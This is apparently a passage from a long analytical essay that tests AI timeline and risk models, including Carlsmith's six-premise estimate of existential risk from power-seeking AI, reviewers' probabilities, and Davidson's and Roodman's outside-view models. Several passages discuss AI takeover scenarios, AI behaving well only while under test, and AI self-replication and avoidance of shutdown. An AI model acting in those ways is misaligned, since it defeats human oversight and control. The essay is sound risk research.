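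Forecasts of when automation will arrive depend much less on how this dispute is resolved. In the sensitivity analysis for METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, the relative importance of labour and computing power had only a modest effect on the date, because both are growing quickly. Chips become decisive in a software-only takeoff, when labour multiplies within months and the supply of chips can't keep up.

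### Evidence on real speed-ups

Companies have used AI to help build AI for several years, but the best-controlled evidence on whether it speeds up developers is also the oldest. In early 2025, METR randomly assigned experienced open-source developers to do some tasks with AI tools and others without. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had actually slowed them down by about 20%. This result is a reason for caution about self-reported speedups, but it is weak evidence about later tools. METR could not simply repeat the trial, because by 2026 many developers were unwilling to work without AI.

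Later evidence therefore comes mostly from surveys. In 2026, technical workers told METR that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Cunningham and colleagues find the size of these figures hard to interpret but think the upward trend is clear.

Anthropic also published a less subjective number. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. In a METR note that July, Kwa tried to work out what this meant for research. If coding took up a share β of researchers' time before AI, and AI helps only with coding, the simplest economic model gives

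researcher uplift = (increase in code)^β.

With β = 0.5, the uplift is √8, or about 2.8. Kwa found that it stays within about 3% of that figure over a wide range of assumptions about how well code can replace other work. If code replaces other work poorly, people move their time away from coding, so an eightfold rise in code means AI has made coding at least 20 times as fast and freed many hours for everything else. If code is a good substitute, people spend most of their time on it, and a much smaller speed-up per hour explains the same eightfold rise.

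The result is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa set at 0.5 because that was roughly the median answer people gave. At β = 0.3, the uplift is 1.9, and at β = 0.7 it is 4.3. Lines of code are also an imperfect measure. Developers in METR's trial wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI, apparently for similar tasks. Correcting for that, and allowing for AI to help less with important code, brings the uplift down to about two. People may also write unimportant code because AI makes it easy or fun. Kwa settled on about 2.5.

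AI progress also depends on chips, so it speeds up by less than the researchers do. Kwa cites Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that progress speeds up by roughly the labour speed-up raised to the power of 0.55. Researcher uplifts of 2.5 and 2.8 would then speed up progress by factors of about 1.7 and 1.8. Both fit Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had not come close to doubling its overall pace. They are also close to the factor of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's November assessment of Anthropic. The agreement is encouraging, but the 0.55 is a guess, and METR staff produced both Kwa's note and the assessment.

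The November assessment is the most direct evidence of acceleration so far. METR had access to internal data and compared Anthropic's recent progress on well-specified tasks with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. It found that progress had roughly doubled. Outsiders can't easily check this finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, had reported a month earlier that it found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. At the end of November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, told an interviewer that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the company's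 recent gains. The two companies may really differ, since they use different models and measure progress differently. Still, the DeepMind report shows that AI can write most of a company's code without much visible effect on the pace of research, as one would expect if people or chips were the bottleneck.

None of this evidence can yet show whether r is above or below 1. Trials, surveys and code counts measure how much AI adds to research effort, which is relevant to estimating m. Estimating r also requires knowing how much software improves as research effort accumulates. The Anthropic and DeepMind findings concern the pace of progress, but both companies were adding chips and staff at the same time, and r determines whether progress would accelerate without those additions. If research effort triples each year, software improves 2.4-fold a year at r = 0.8 and 3.7-fold at r = 1.2. The published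 interval for algorithmic progress in language models, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, includes both rates.

AI companies could narrow this down without revealing much about their methods. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the training compute of their recent models and how they split research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. They also suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A much cheaper alternative is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both.

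Otherwise, the clearest test of r would be takeoff itself. Davidson expected the first doubling of software efficiency after full automation to take a month or less. If that doubling took 30 days and chips were no bottleneck, the next would take 27 days at r = 1.2 and 36 days at r = 0.8, and noisy measurements could easily hide the difference. The fifth doubling would take 19 days at r = 1.2 and 60 days at r = 0.8, which would be easier to tell apart. But at r = 1.2, the fifth doubling would end only four months after full automation, with software already 32 times as efficient.

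## Testing a chain of probabilities: decompositions of catastrophic risk

Models of catastrophe can't be tested while their estimates are still useful, unlike takeoff models, which would be tested within months of full automation. If AI causes no catastrophe this century, that outcome will fit an estimate of 5% about as well as one of 0.1%. In the meantime, people can examine how the estimate was built.

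While at Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a risk decomposition that put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. He roughly defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures open to humanity.

### Six premises and their product

The argument is about what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These AIs outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. Each premise is conditional on all the earlier ones being true.

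| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
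| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith concentrated on the four middle premises. He based his probability for the first premise on his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on Open Philanthropy's research, and he wrote that he had not thought much about the last premise.

Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build an AI that would never seek power in any situation, but he gave premise 3 only 40% because an AI only has to behave well in the situations it meets. He also expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release, unless the AI hid them. Premise 5 requires much more harm than the trillion dollars of damage in premise 4, which is only about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, and people would have strong reasons to respond.

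In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but didn't change the six numbers in the report. Even with the first two premises at 100%, the product is only 9.9% if the rest are unchanged. So to get above 10%, he must have become more pessimistic about at least one later premise, or given more weight to catastrophes that the premises don't cover.

### How far small changes move the answer

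Lowering the probability of every premise by ten percentage points gives 1.6%. Raising each by ten points, with the last one capped at 100%, gives 12.7%. The second answer is about eight times the first, though few people could say whether their confidence in one of these premises is 55% or 65%.

Both calculations assume that all six errors are in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a typical ten-point error on each premise gives a range of only about 3% to 8%. Errors in the two 40% premises affect the result most, because ten points is a quarter of 40% but only an eighth of the 80% given to premise 2.

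Carlsmith ran a similar test with his own low and high estimates and got about 1% and 40%. Six steps with a probability of 61% each would multiply to his original answer, six of 46% to the low one, and six of 86% to the high one. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind, and he gave this as a reason not to put much weight on the numbers.

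### What the reviewers entered

Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of the draft from philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters, and published 12 of them along with the reviewers' probabilities. Nine reviewers gave a probability for each of the six premises. In 2023, the company Good Judgment collected probabilities for the same premises from 21 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of forecasting short-term questions. The bottom row of the table shows the superforecasters' aggregated medians.

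| Forecaster | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
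| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

The other three reviewers each changed the chain. Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, merged several steps and put the risk at more than 77%. The philosopher David Wallace left out the last premise and got 2%. An anonymous computer scientist skipped premise 3 and got less than 0.001%.

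The highest overall estimate is nearly four million times the lowest. Most of that gap comes from two of David Thorstad's answers, 0.1% on premise 3 and 0.5% on premise 5. If he had given Carlsmith's 40% for both, the product of his answers would be 0.7%, well within the range of the other reviewers' estimates.

Among the eight others who gave all six probabilities, premises 3 and 5 again mattered most, each accounting for about a quarter of the spread in the final products on a logarithmic scale. Premise 1 accounts for a fifth, and premise 2, on incentives, for almost none. Each person's product typically differs from the group's middle value by a factor of about 5.7, but the factor would have been about 3.4 if answers to different premises had been unrelated. It is larger because people who were pessimistic about one premise tended to be pessimistic about others, so their errors are probably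 not independent either.

The superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that companies would build dangerous systems, but far less likely that the systems would take control. Their probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice his figure, while those for the last three multiply to 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his.

Some of this disagreement may come from different readings of the premises. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* asked for rough probabilities on "imprecisely operationalized claims", and the computer scientist who gave the sixth premise less than 0.1% may have misread it. Carlsmith acknowledged that people who disagree about a premise may have different claims in mind.

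### Whether splitting a risk into steps makes it look smaller

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination, and put Trump's chance at 2%. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* uses this estimate as its example of a general mistake, in which someone lists many stages, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies them into a very small number.

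Multiplying the probabilities is mathematically valid if each is conditional on the earlier stages, but people find this conditioning hard. In a passage that Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Yudkowsky suggests that Silver judged the later stages using his original picture of the race, without imagining how he would see Trump after several wins. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. According to *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a wiki article, Silver's numbers implied at most a 50% chance of passing each of the remaining two, or 25% for both, while prediction markets put Trump's chances at 75%. Trump's victory alone doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but the gap between 25% and 75% suggests that Silver had not updated his probabilities for the later stages enough.

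The number of steps can also bias the result, because people hesitate to enter probabilities close to 100%. Suppose a forecaster splits an event with a true probability of 60% into four steps, each with a true probability of 88%. If they cautiously enter 80% for each step, they will get 41%. A commenter on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* pointed out that even ten irrelevant steps, such as the universe not collapsing first, would lower the result by nearly a tenth if forecasters were too modest to enter more than 99% for each.

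There is some evidence of this bias among the reviewers. Ben Garfinkel was surprised that his numbers multiplied to only 0.4%, since he would have guessed closer to 2%. Daniel Kokotajlo's multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%, partly because he distrusted the chain. The superforecasters' six medians multiply to 0.2%, against an overall median of 1%, although the medians of separate questions don't have to multiply to the overall median. In each case the chain gave a lower answer than the direct estimate, but we can't tell from this which is closer to the truth.

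Soares objected to the direction of the argument. He thought survival needs many things to go right, so the chain should list the conditions for survival instead of the conditions for catastrophe. If survival needs three things and each has a 60% chance, humanity survives 22% of the time and the risk is 78%. Multiplying moderate probabilities then gives a high risk instead of a low one. Eli Lifland similarly argued in his review that Carlsmith's framing encourages people to look for ways to avoid one disaster when they should ask what would make the world lastingly safe.

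But a survival chain can also leave out alternatives. If alignment fails, people might still contain the systems or correct the damage, so not every item on the list is necessary. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the corresponding error when someone combines many possible routes to an outcome. If someone estimates the probability of each of ten independent routes to disaster at 10%, the total risk comes to 65%. If the true figure for each is 3%, the total is 26%.

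In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) examines a model in which disaster happens only if several layers of protection all fail. He argues that, because of how the layers depend on one another, someone with no opinion about the individual layers should put the risk higher than it first appears.

Carlsmith accepted that his premises leave out some scenarios, such as one in which an AI could seek power without meeting his definition of an APS system. He therefore called the product of his probabilities a lower bound and said he would add a percentage point or two. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* noted that a narrow definition can lower an estimate simply by moving some risks into another category. The difference was modest for Lifland, who gave 30% for Carlsmith's scenario and 35% to 40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI.

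To test for bias from the number of steps, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises. He gave 65% to APS systems being feasible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build than attractive but dangerous ones, and 20% to the dangerous ones causing a catastrophe. The product is 4.6%, close to his original estimate. He also wrote versions that estimate the probability of things going well. These checks don't show much, because he already knew the answer from the six-step version and tried to keep his numbers consistent. He also doubted that they removed much of the possible bias, and after the reviews he told Garfinkel that he was sympathetic to the idea that the chain had pushed estimates down.

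His better reply is that the alternatives also have problems. Forecasting the outcome directly, or in very few steps, can hide how many things have to happen. Some events do depend on a long series of conditions, and a bias in one method doesn't show that another is more accurate. It is sensible to make both kinds of estimate and investigate when they differ. Garfinkel's differed by a factor of about five.

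### Replacing single numbers with distributions

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Alex Bates, who posts online as Froolow, used a range of values for each conditional probability instead of a single number. His best estimate of the probability of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI was 1.6%, but his preferred result was that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. The title and method come from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, which uses the example of a galaxy that may be empty.

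Suppose a chain has six independent steps, and the probability of each step is sampled as either 25% or 95%, with even odds. The average for each step is 60%, and multiplying the six averages gives 4.7%. There are 64 possible combinations of the sampled values.

| Steps at 95% | Combinations | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 74% |
| 5 | 6 | 19% |
| 4 | 15 | 5.1% |
| 3 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 2 or fewer | 22 | 0.4% or less |

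The median risk is 1.3%, and two thirds of the combinations give a risk below 3%. But the mean is still 4.7%, the same as with single numbers. The seven riskiest combinations, about a ninth of all combinations, account for 63% of the risk.

The mean is the relevant figure for estimating the probability of a catastrophe. A forecaster who thinks there is a one in 64 chance that the risk is 74% has to include that possibility at its full weight. The Fermi paradox is different because it concerns whether the number of civilisations is zero. In the hypothetical galaxy, the average number was 100 with or without sampling. Sampling changed the probability of zero, because thousands of civilisations in one possible galaxy raise the average without making another possible galaxy any less empty. The catastrophe estimate doesn't involve going from an average to the probability of zero, so the analogy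 doesn't justify a lower probability.

Commenters on *Dissolving AI Risk* questioned how Bates had averaged his results. Forecasters who combine several people's estimates often use the geometric mean of the odds, which gives less weight to high outliers than an ordinary average. One commenter defended this method as a good default for forecasters of similar skill, but noted that Toby Ord had objected to it. The method is harder to justify when the numbers are the risks in different possible worlds. If the risk is equally likely to be 50% or 0.5%, the chance of a catastrophe is about 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 6.6%, and an insurer who used that figure to set prices would charge too little to cover its expected losses.

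The choice between mean and median matters just as much for Carlsmith's 12 reviewers, whose overall estimates have a median just under 3% and a mean of about 17%. Three reviewers' high estimates account for almost all of the mean, but the median would be the same if those three had each said 10%.

Another critic objected that Bates had varied the inputs but kept the equation fixed, and expected that uncertainty about the equation would raise the estimate substantially. Bates agreed that a fuller treatment would need both kinds of uncertainty. But the estimated risk fell by about a third in one variant with a different structure, which lets a solution to alignment and a catastrophe arrive in either order.

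Treating the steps as independent has a larger effect. If the six steps in the example are either all at 95% or all at 25%, the mean rises from 4.7% to 37%. Carlsmith himself had tried sampling and warned that it missed some correlations, and the reviewers' answers suggest that he was right.

Bates's result is still useful as a description of the uncertainty. If most of the risk lies in a minority of possible worlds, finding out whether ours is one of them is very valuable. Bates recommended that funders spend more on finding this out.

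### Which premises the evidence has moved

The first premise has gained the most support since 2021, from the growth in METR's time horizons and the forecasts of automated AI research by 2027. Neither covers every kind of task Carlsmith had in mind, such as military strategy, but the premise requires only one such ability, by 2070. The lowest estimates, between 10% and 30%, now look much too low. Raising the premise's probability to 95% and changing nothing else would increase Wallace's overall estimate from 2% to about 16%, and Carlsmith's original one from 5% to 7.5%.

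Premise 2 also looks stronger. Carlsmith mainly doubted whether useful AI would need to plan, since collections of narrow tools might handle most tasks. Companies have since chosen to build agents that carry out long coding tasks, and OpenAI now gives such work a much larger share of its research computing power. Strategic awareness is less certain, because an agent can complete a long software task without understanding what it could gain from power over people.

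Premise 3 is harder to score because it compares two difficulties that nobody has measured, but one part of it can be tested in advance. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises and adds a precondition, situational awareness: an AI knows that it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. An AI that can tell the difference could behave well in tests and badly afterwards. If researchers find that models have this ability, Carlsmith's expectation that testing would catch many problems is less well supported, though the ability alone doesn't show that a model wants to deceive anyone.

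Faster progress also affects the later premises. Carlsmith was hopeful about premise 3 partly because 50 years is a long time to work on the problem. For premise 5, he thought people would have a better chance of correcting failures if AI improved gradually. A date in the late 2020s and an accelerating pace weaken both arguments. With the first two premises at 95% and an illustrative ten percentage points added to each of premises 3, 4 and 5, the product is 16%. Evidence for an earlier date can therefore raise the estimate through the later premises as well as through premise 1. Reviewers who gave low numbers for premise 1 may also have been relying on the extra time in their estimates for later premises.

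AI has not caused anywhere near a trillion dollars of damage, so there is no direct evidence on premise 4 or on how people would respond after such a disaster. Attempts to slow AI development before such a disaster count slightly against both premises. Amodei's proposed waiting period is an example, but a delay of a few months is short compared with the decades Carlsmith was considering. The main remaining uncertainty is whether society would correct the failures in time, and the superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith most on this question.

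### What could change forecasters' minds

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, tried to find out whether earlier evidence could settle such disagreements. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The participants spent eight weeks reading, debating and making forecasts. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

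The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three did so because of the political response to AI after GPT-4's release, not because of the debate. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

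These figures are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's, because the study counted only human extinction or a million-year collapse to a tiny population or economy, whereas Carlsmith also counted futures in which people survive but are disempowered. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one commenter thought extinction was about one-fifth as likely as an extremely bad outcome of some kind. The definition explains only part of the gap, because the groups also gave 32% and 1% for AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years.

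The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's estimates, and collected forecasts on the most promising. Nearly all of these would be settled by 2030. For each, participants gave the probability of the event and the probability of catastrophe if it happened. The researchers then calculated what the participant's estimate would have to be if it did not happen:

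P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(catastrophe | event) + P(no event) × P(catastrophe | no event).

For example, someone whose overall estimate is 25% might give a 20% chance to an event that would lower it to 6.2%. If the event does not happen, the estimate must rise to 29.7%. By the same equation, a sceptic at 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance to evidence that would raise the estimate to 1%.

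The question that would most reduce the disagreement between the groups was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%, if it happened. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance and would put the risk of catastrophe at about 23% if it did not happen. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

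Several popular topics were even less useful. Faster US economic growth before 2030 would not have changed the median member's view in either group. Both groups were most interested in whether people like themselves changed their minds. For the concerned participants, that meant alignment researchers, whose views would not have affected the median sceptic. The sceptics wanted to see demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, and many of them distrusted theoretical arguments with several steps, such as Carlsmith's.

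Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics and the concerned group agreed much more about longer periods. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in most economically important fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Evidence for Carlsmith's first premise may not persuade the sceptics, because most of them already accept something like it.

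The study also raises doubts about conditional forecasts. One crux was whether two AI disasters would occur before 2030, the second deadlier than the first. When the concerned participants had ten minutes to answer, their median estimate was that such disasters would raise the chance of an existential catastrophe to 37%. When they had about an hour, the median was 17%, lower than their estimate without any disasters. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%, perhaps because some people expected the disasters to provoke a strong response and others took them as a sign that control was already failing. Carlsmith's fifth premise requires a very similar judgment, and changing its probability from 17% to 37% would more than double his final estimate.

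## Testing the choice of comparison: base rates and long-run growth curves

Many sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study distrusted multi-step theoretical arguments about AI. Some models avoid such arguments by leaving out almost everything about AI systems. They extrapolate from how long comparable projects have taken, or from the long-run growth of the world economy. Psychologists call this the outside view. It needs few inputs, but the modeller has to decide what AI is comparable to.

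### Counting failed years

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person hears how much effort went into AI and that nobody has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as any human. Davidson asked what probability this person should give to AGI by the end of 2036.

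Davidson started from Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of an event from a record of successes and failures. After 64 years of research without AGI, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036. But it would also have given a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% within ten years, which is far too optimistic for such an ambitious project.

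Davidson therefore kept the rule and lowered its starting point. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/k, the chance after m failed years is 1/(k + m). The chance of failing n more times in a row is

(k + m − 1)/(k + m) × (k + m)/(k + m + 1) × … × (k + m + n − 2)/(k + m + n − 1).

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (k + m − 1)/(k + m + n − 1). The chance of at least one success is therefore

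P = n ÷ (k − 1 + m + n).

With 64 failed years by 2020 and 16 years left until 2036, P is 8.9% for k = 100, 4.2% for k = 300 and 1.5% for k = 1000. The formula also assumes a rate at which failures should lower the estimate, and the other setting that Davidson found reasonable cuts the 4.2% to 3.6%.

The failures lower the estimate only slightly. With k = 300, a forecaster in 1956 would have given AGI a 5.1% chance within 16 years. After 64 years of failure, the chance for the next 16 years is still 4.2%. A much lower estimate requires assuming that AGI already looked like a project of many centuries before research began.

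The first-year probability therefore decides the answer, and nobody can measure it. Davidson looked at four comparison classes:

| Comparison class | First-year probability |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | 1/3000 at the least, 1/300 or 1/50 as estimates |
| Transformative technologies that scientific fields are trying to build now | below 1/100 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 |
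| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 |

He considered the first class the most relevant, but he had to adjust for the fact that his 11 historical examples, which took a median of 75 years to complete, were all successes. He considered the conjectures the least relevant, although they had the best data. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle, and called all the arguments for it fairly weak.

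### Changing the start date and the unit

Davidson also tested different start dates for the count. Someone might start in 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, or in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work.

| First-year probability | From 2000 | From 1956 | From 5000 BC | From 5000 BC, weighting years by economic growth |
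|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 0.22% | 4.0% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 0.22% | 2.7% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.20% | 1.2% |

If the count starts in ancient times and every year has equal weight, the estimate is about 0.2% whatever the first-year probability, because a year in the Bronze Age counts as much as a year of modern research. Weighting the years by economic growth removes most of the effect of the early start.

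The definition of a trial makes more difference. Besides a calendar year, Davidson defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI, or as a 1% increase in the computing power of the largest training run. Both quantities were growing fast, so these definitions give many more trials before 2036.

| Unit of trial | Low | Central | High | High, starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
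| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson's overall estimate of the probability of AGI was 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100. To get it, he intuitively chose weights of 30% for each unit and 10% for the possibility that AGI can never be built.

A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* called the framework useless, arguing that research has no clear-cut "first trial" to which one could assign a sensible probability. Davidson agreed that a constant chance per trial is unrealistic. As a check, he built a version in which researchers must complete several steps in order. It gave much lower probabilities in the early years, but after about 50 years the two versions agreed within a factor of two. They agree partly because neither includes information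 about how many steps remain. The result is therefore robust to the shape of the model only for someone who has no idea how far along the research is.

### A curve through 12,000 years of output

David Roodman, an economist who was then Davidson's colleague at Open Philanthropy, used a different record. His *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fitted a curve to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Measured in 1990 dollars, annual output rose from $1.6 billion to about $74 trillion over that period, and on average it grew faster as the economy got larger.

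If the growth rate rises with a power of output, the curve has to reach infinity on a definite date. The points Roodman gives for his best-fitting line imply roughly

output = $30.7 quadrillion ÷ (2047 − year)^1.8.

Each doubling then takes 32% less time than the one before. Starting from 2019, the first takes nine years and the second about six, and infinitely many fit into the 28 years before 2047. The AI 2027 superexponential curve has the same form, but each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

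Roodman argues that this is more than curve-fitting. Standard growth models avoid the explosion because technology in them improves at a fixed rate, however rich the world becomes. Roodman instead supposes that people invest part of their output in technology as well as in labour, capital and skills. In his example, technology and every other input double in the first generation, so output rises from 1 to 4. The larger output allows more investment, so technology and the other inputs all triple in the next generation, and output reaches 36.

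Roodman added random shocks at every moment to allow for plagues, wars and lucky inventions. A shock has lasting effects because a larger economy also grows faster afterwards. The economy took off by 3000 BCE in some simulated histories and still had not by 5000 CE in others. When he calculated the odds from 2019 onwards, the explosion was practically certain, with an estimated median date of 2047, although he had hoped that randomness would make it merely possible. The 95% confidence range of 16 years either way applies only to that median. It doesn't cover how far random shocks could move the explosion itself, or the possibility that the equation is wrong. In a related model without random shocks, the explosion turned into a collapse when Roodman added natural resources that growth depletes.

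He also ran a backcast, fitting the model only to the data before a given date and checking where the next actual value fell among its simulations. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, so the model underestimated growth during the industrial revolution. All four values since 1990 fell at low percentiles. Growth over the past 50 years has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. On the fitted line, output grows 2.5-fold between 2000 and 2019, but actual output only doubled. By 2026, the line shows the world economy growing about 8.5% a year.

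In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extrapolated world population in the same way and predicted, apparently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The forecast soon went wrong, as population growth peaked in 1968 and has since halved. A reader commenting on *Modeling the Human Trajectory* gave the usual explanation, that above a certain income people stop turning economic gains into more children. More output then no longer leads to more people and so more ideas, a feedback that probably drove much of the earlier acceleration.

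AI could restore that feedback if output can buy more AI researchers. But then Roodman's curve can't predict when AI will arrive, because it assumes the feedback is already working. A commenter in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* added that periods of stagnation tend to persist, which Roodman's model doesn't account for, and guessed that this alone would delay the explosion by 20 to 40 years.

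### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of explosive economic growth in recent US data. He defined a singularity as growth above 20% a year. In his model, a singularity depends on whether information capital, such as computers and software, can easily replace labour (an elasticity of substitution above 1). If it can, capital's share of income approaches 100%, and the economy comes to consist of information capital producing more information capital. In his simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital becoming 10% more productive each year, growth takes off after about 70 years.

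Nordhaus derived six tests from the model. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates three of them every month and adds other indicators.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus, 2017 | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | Dropped, hard to measure |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Negative | Neutral |
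| Capital's share of income rises | Positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster than output | Negative | Dropped, direction unclear |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Positive | Mild or strong, depending on the measure |
| Official statistics miss productivity gains | Negative | Dropped, hard to measure |

For the two positive tests, Nordhaus extended the trends until each share reached 80%, the level at which growth passed 20% in his simulation. Capital's share of income would reach that level in 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital's share would take more than a century. These dates depend on the shares continuing to rise at their past pace, which people who expect an AI-driven growth explosion dispute.

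In July 2026, two of Stanford's 12 indicators showed strong evidence of a transformation, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Even the two strong results provide little information about AI. Both indicators have an old upward trend, and because the lab compares each indicator with its 2010 level, such a trend can count as strong evidence just by continuing.

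The productivity data are also open to interpretation. US labour productivity grew 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown 2.4% a year since 2022, according to *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS thinks the pattern across industries looks more like companies shedding workers they had kept on during the pandemic than like a gain from new technology.

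Economists disagree about which signs would precede a singularity. Nordhaus expected capital to grow faster than output, while the Stanford lab expects that each unit of capital would eventually produce more, so the ratio of capital to output would fall. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes a model in which runaway growth doesn't require Nordhaus's central condition. Data and capital accumulate together, each making the other more productive, until capital can replace labour in the tasks themselves. A negative result on Nordhaus's tests is therefore stronger evidence against his route to a singularity than against the others.

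### Whether the comparison does the work

The best case for these models is that they discipline intuition. Davidson's formula has so few parts that anyone who finds 4% absurd can see which one to dispute. The models are also useful against the claim that transformative AI is too strange to take seriously. The forum post *How Roodman's GWP model translates to TAI timelines* advises against using Roodman's curve to predict AI, but recommends it as a reply to people who call such a change unprecedented. In a later report on growth, Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, Davidson concluded that economics gives no good reason to rule out an explosion this century. (Coefficient Giving is Open Philanthropy's new name.)

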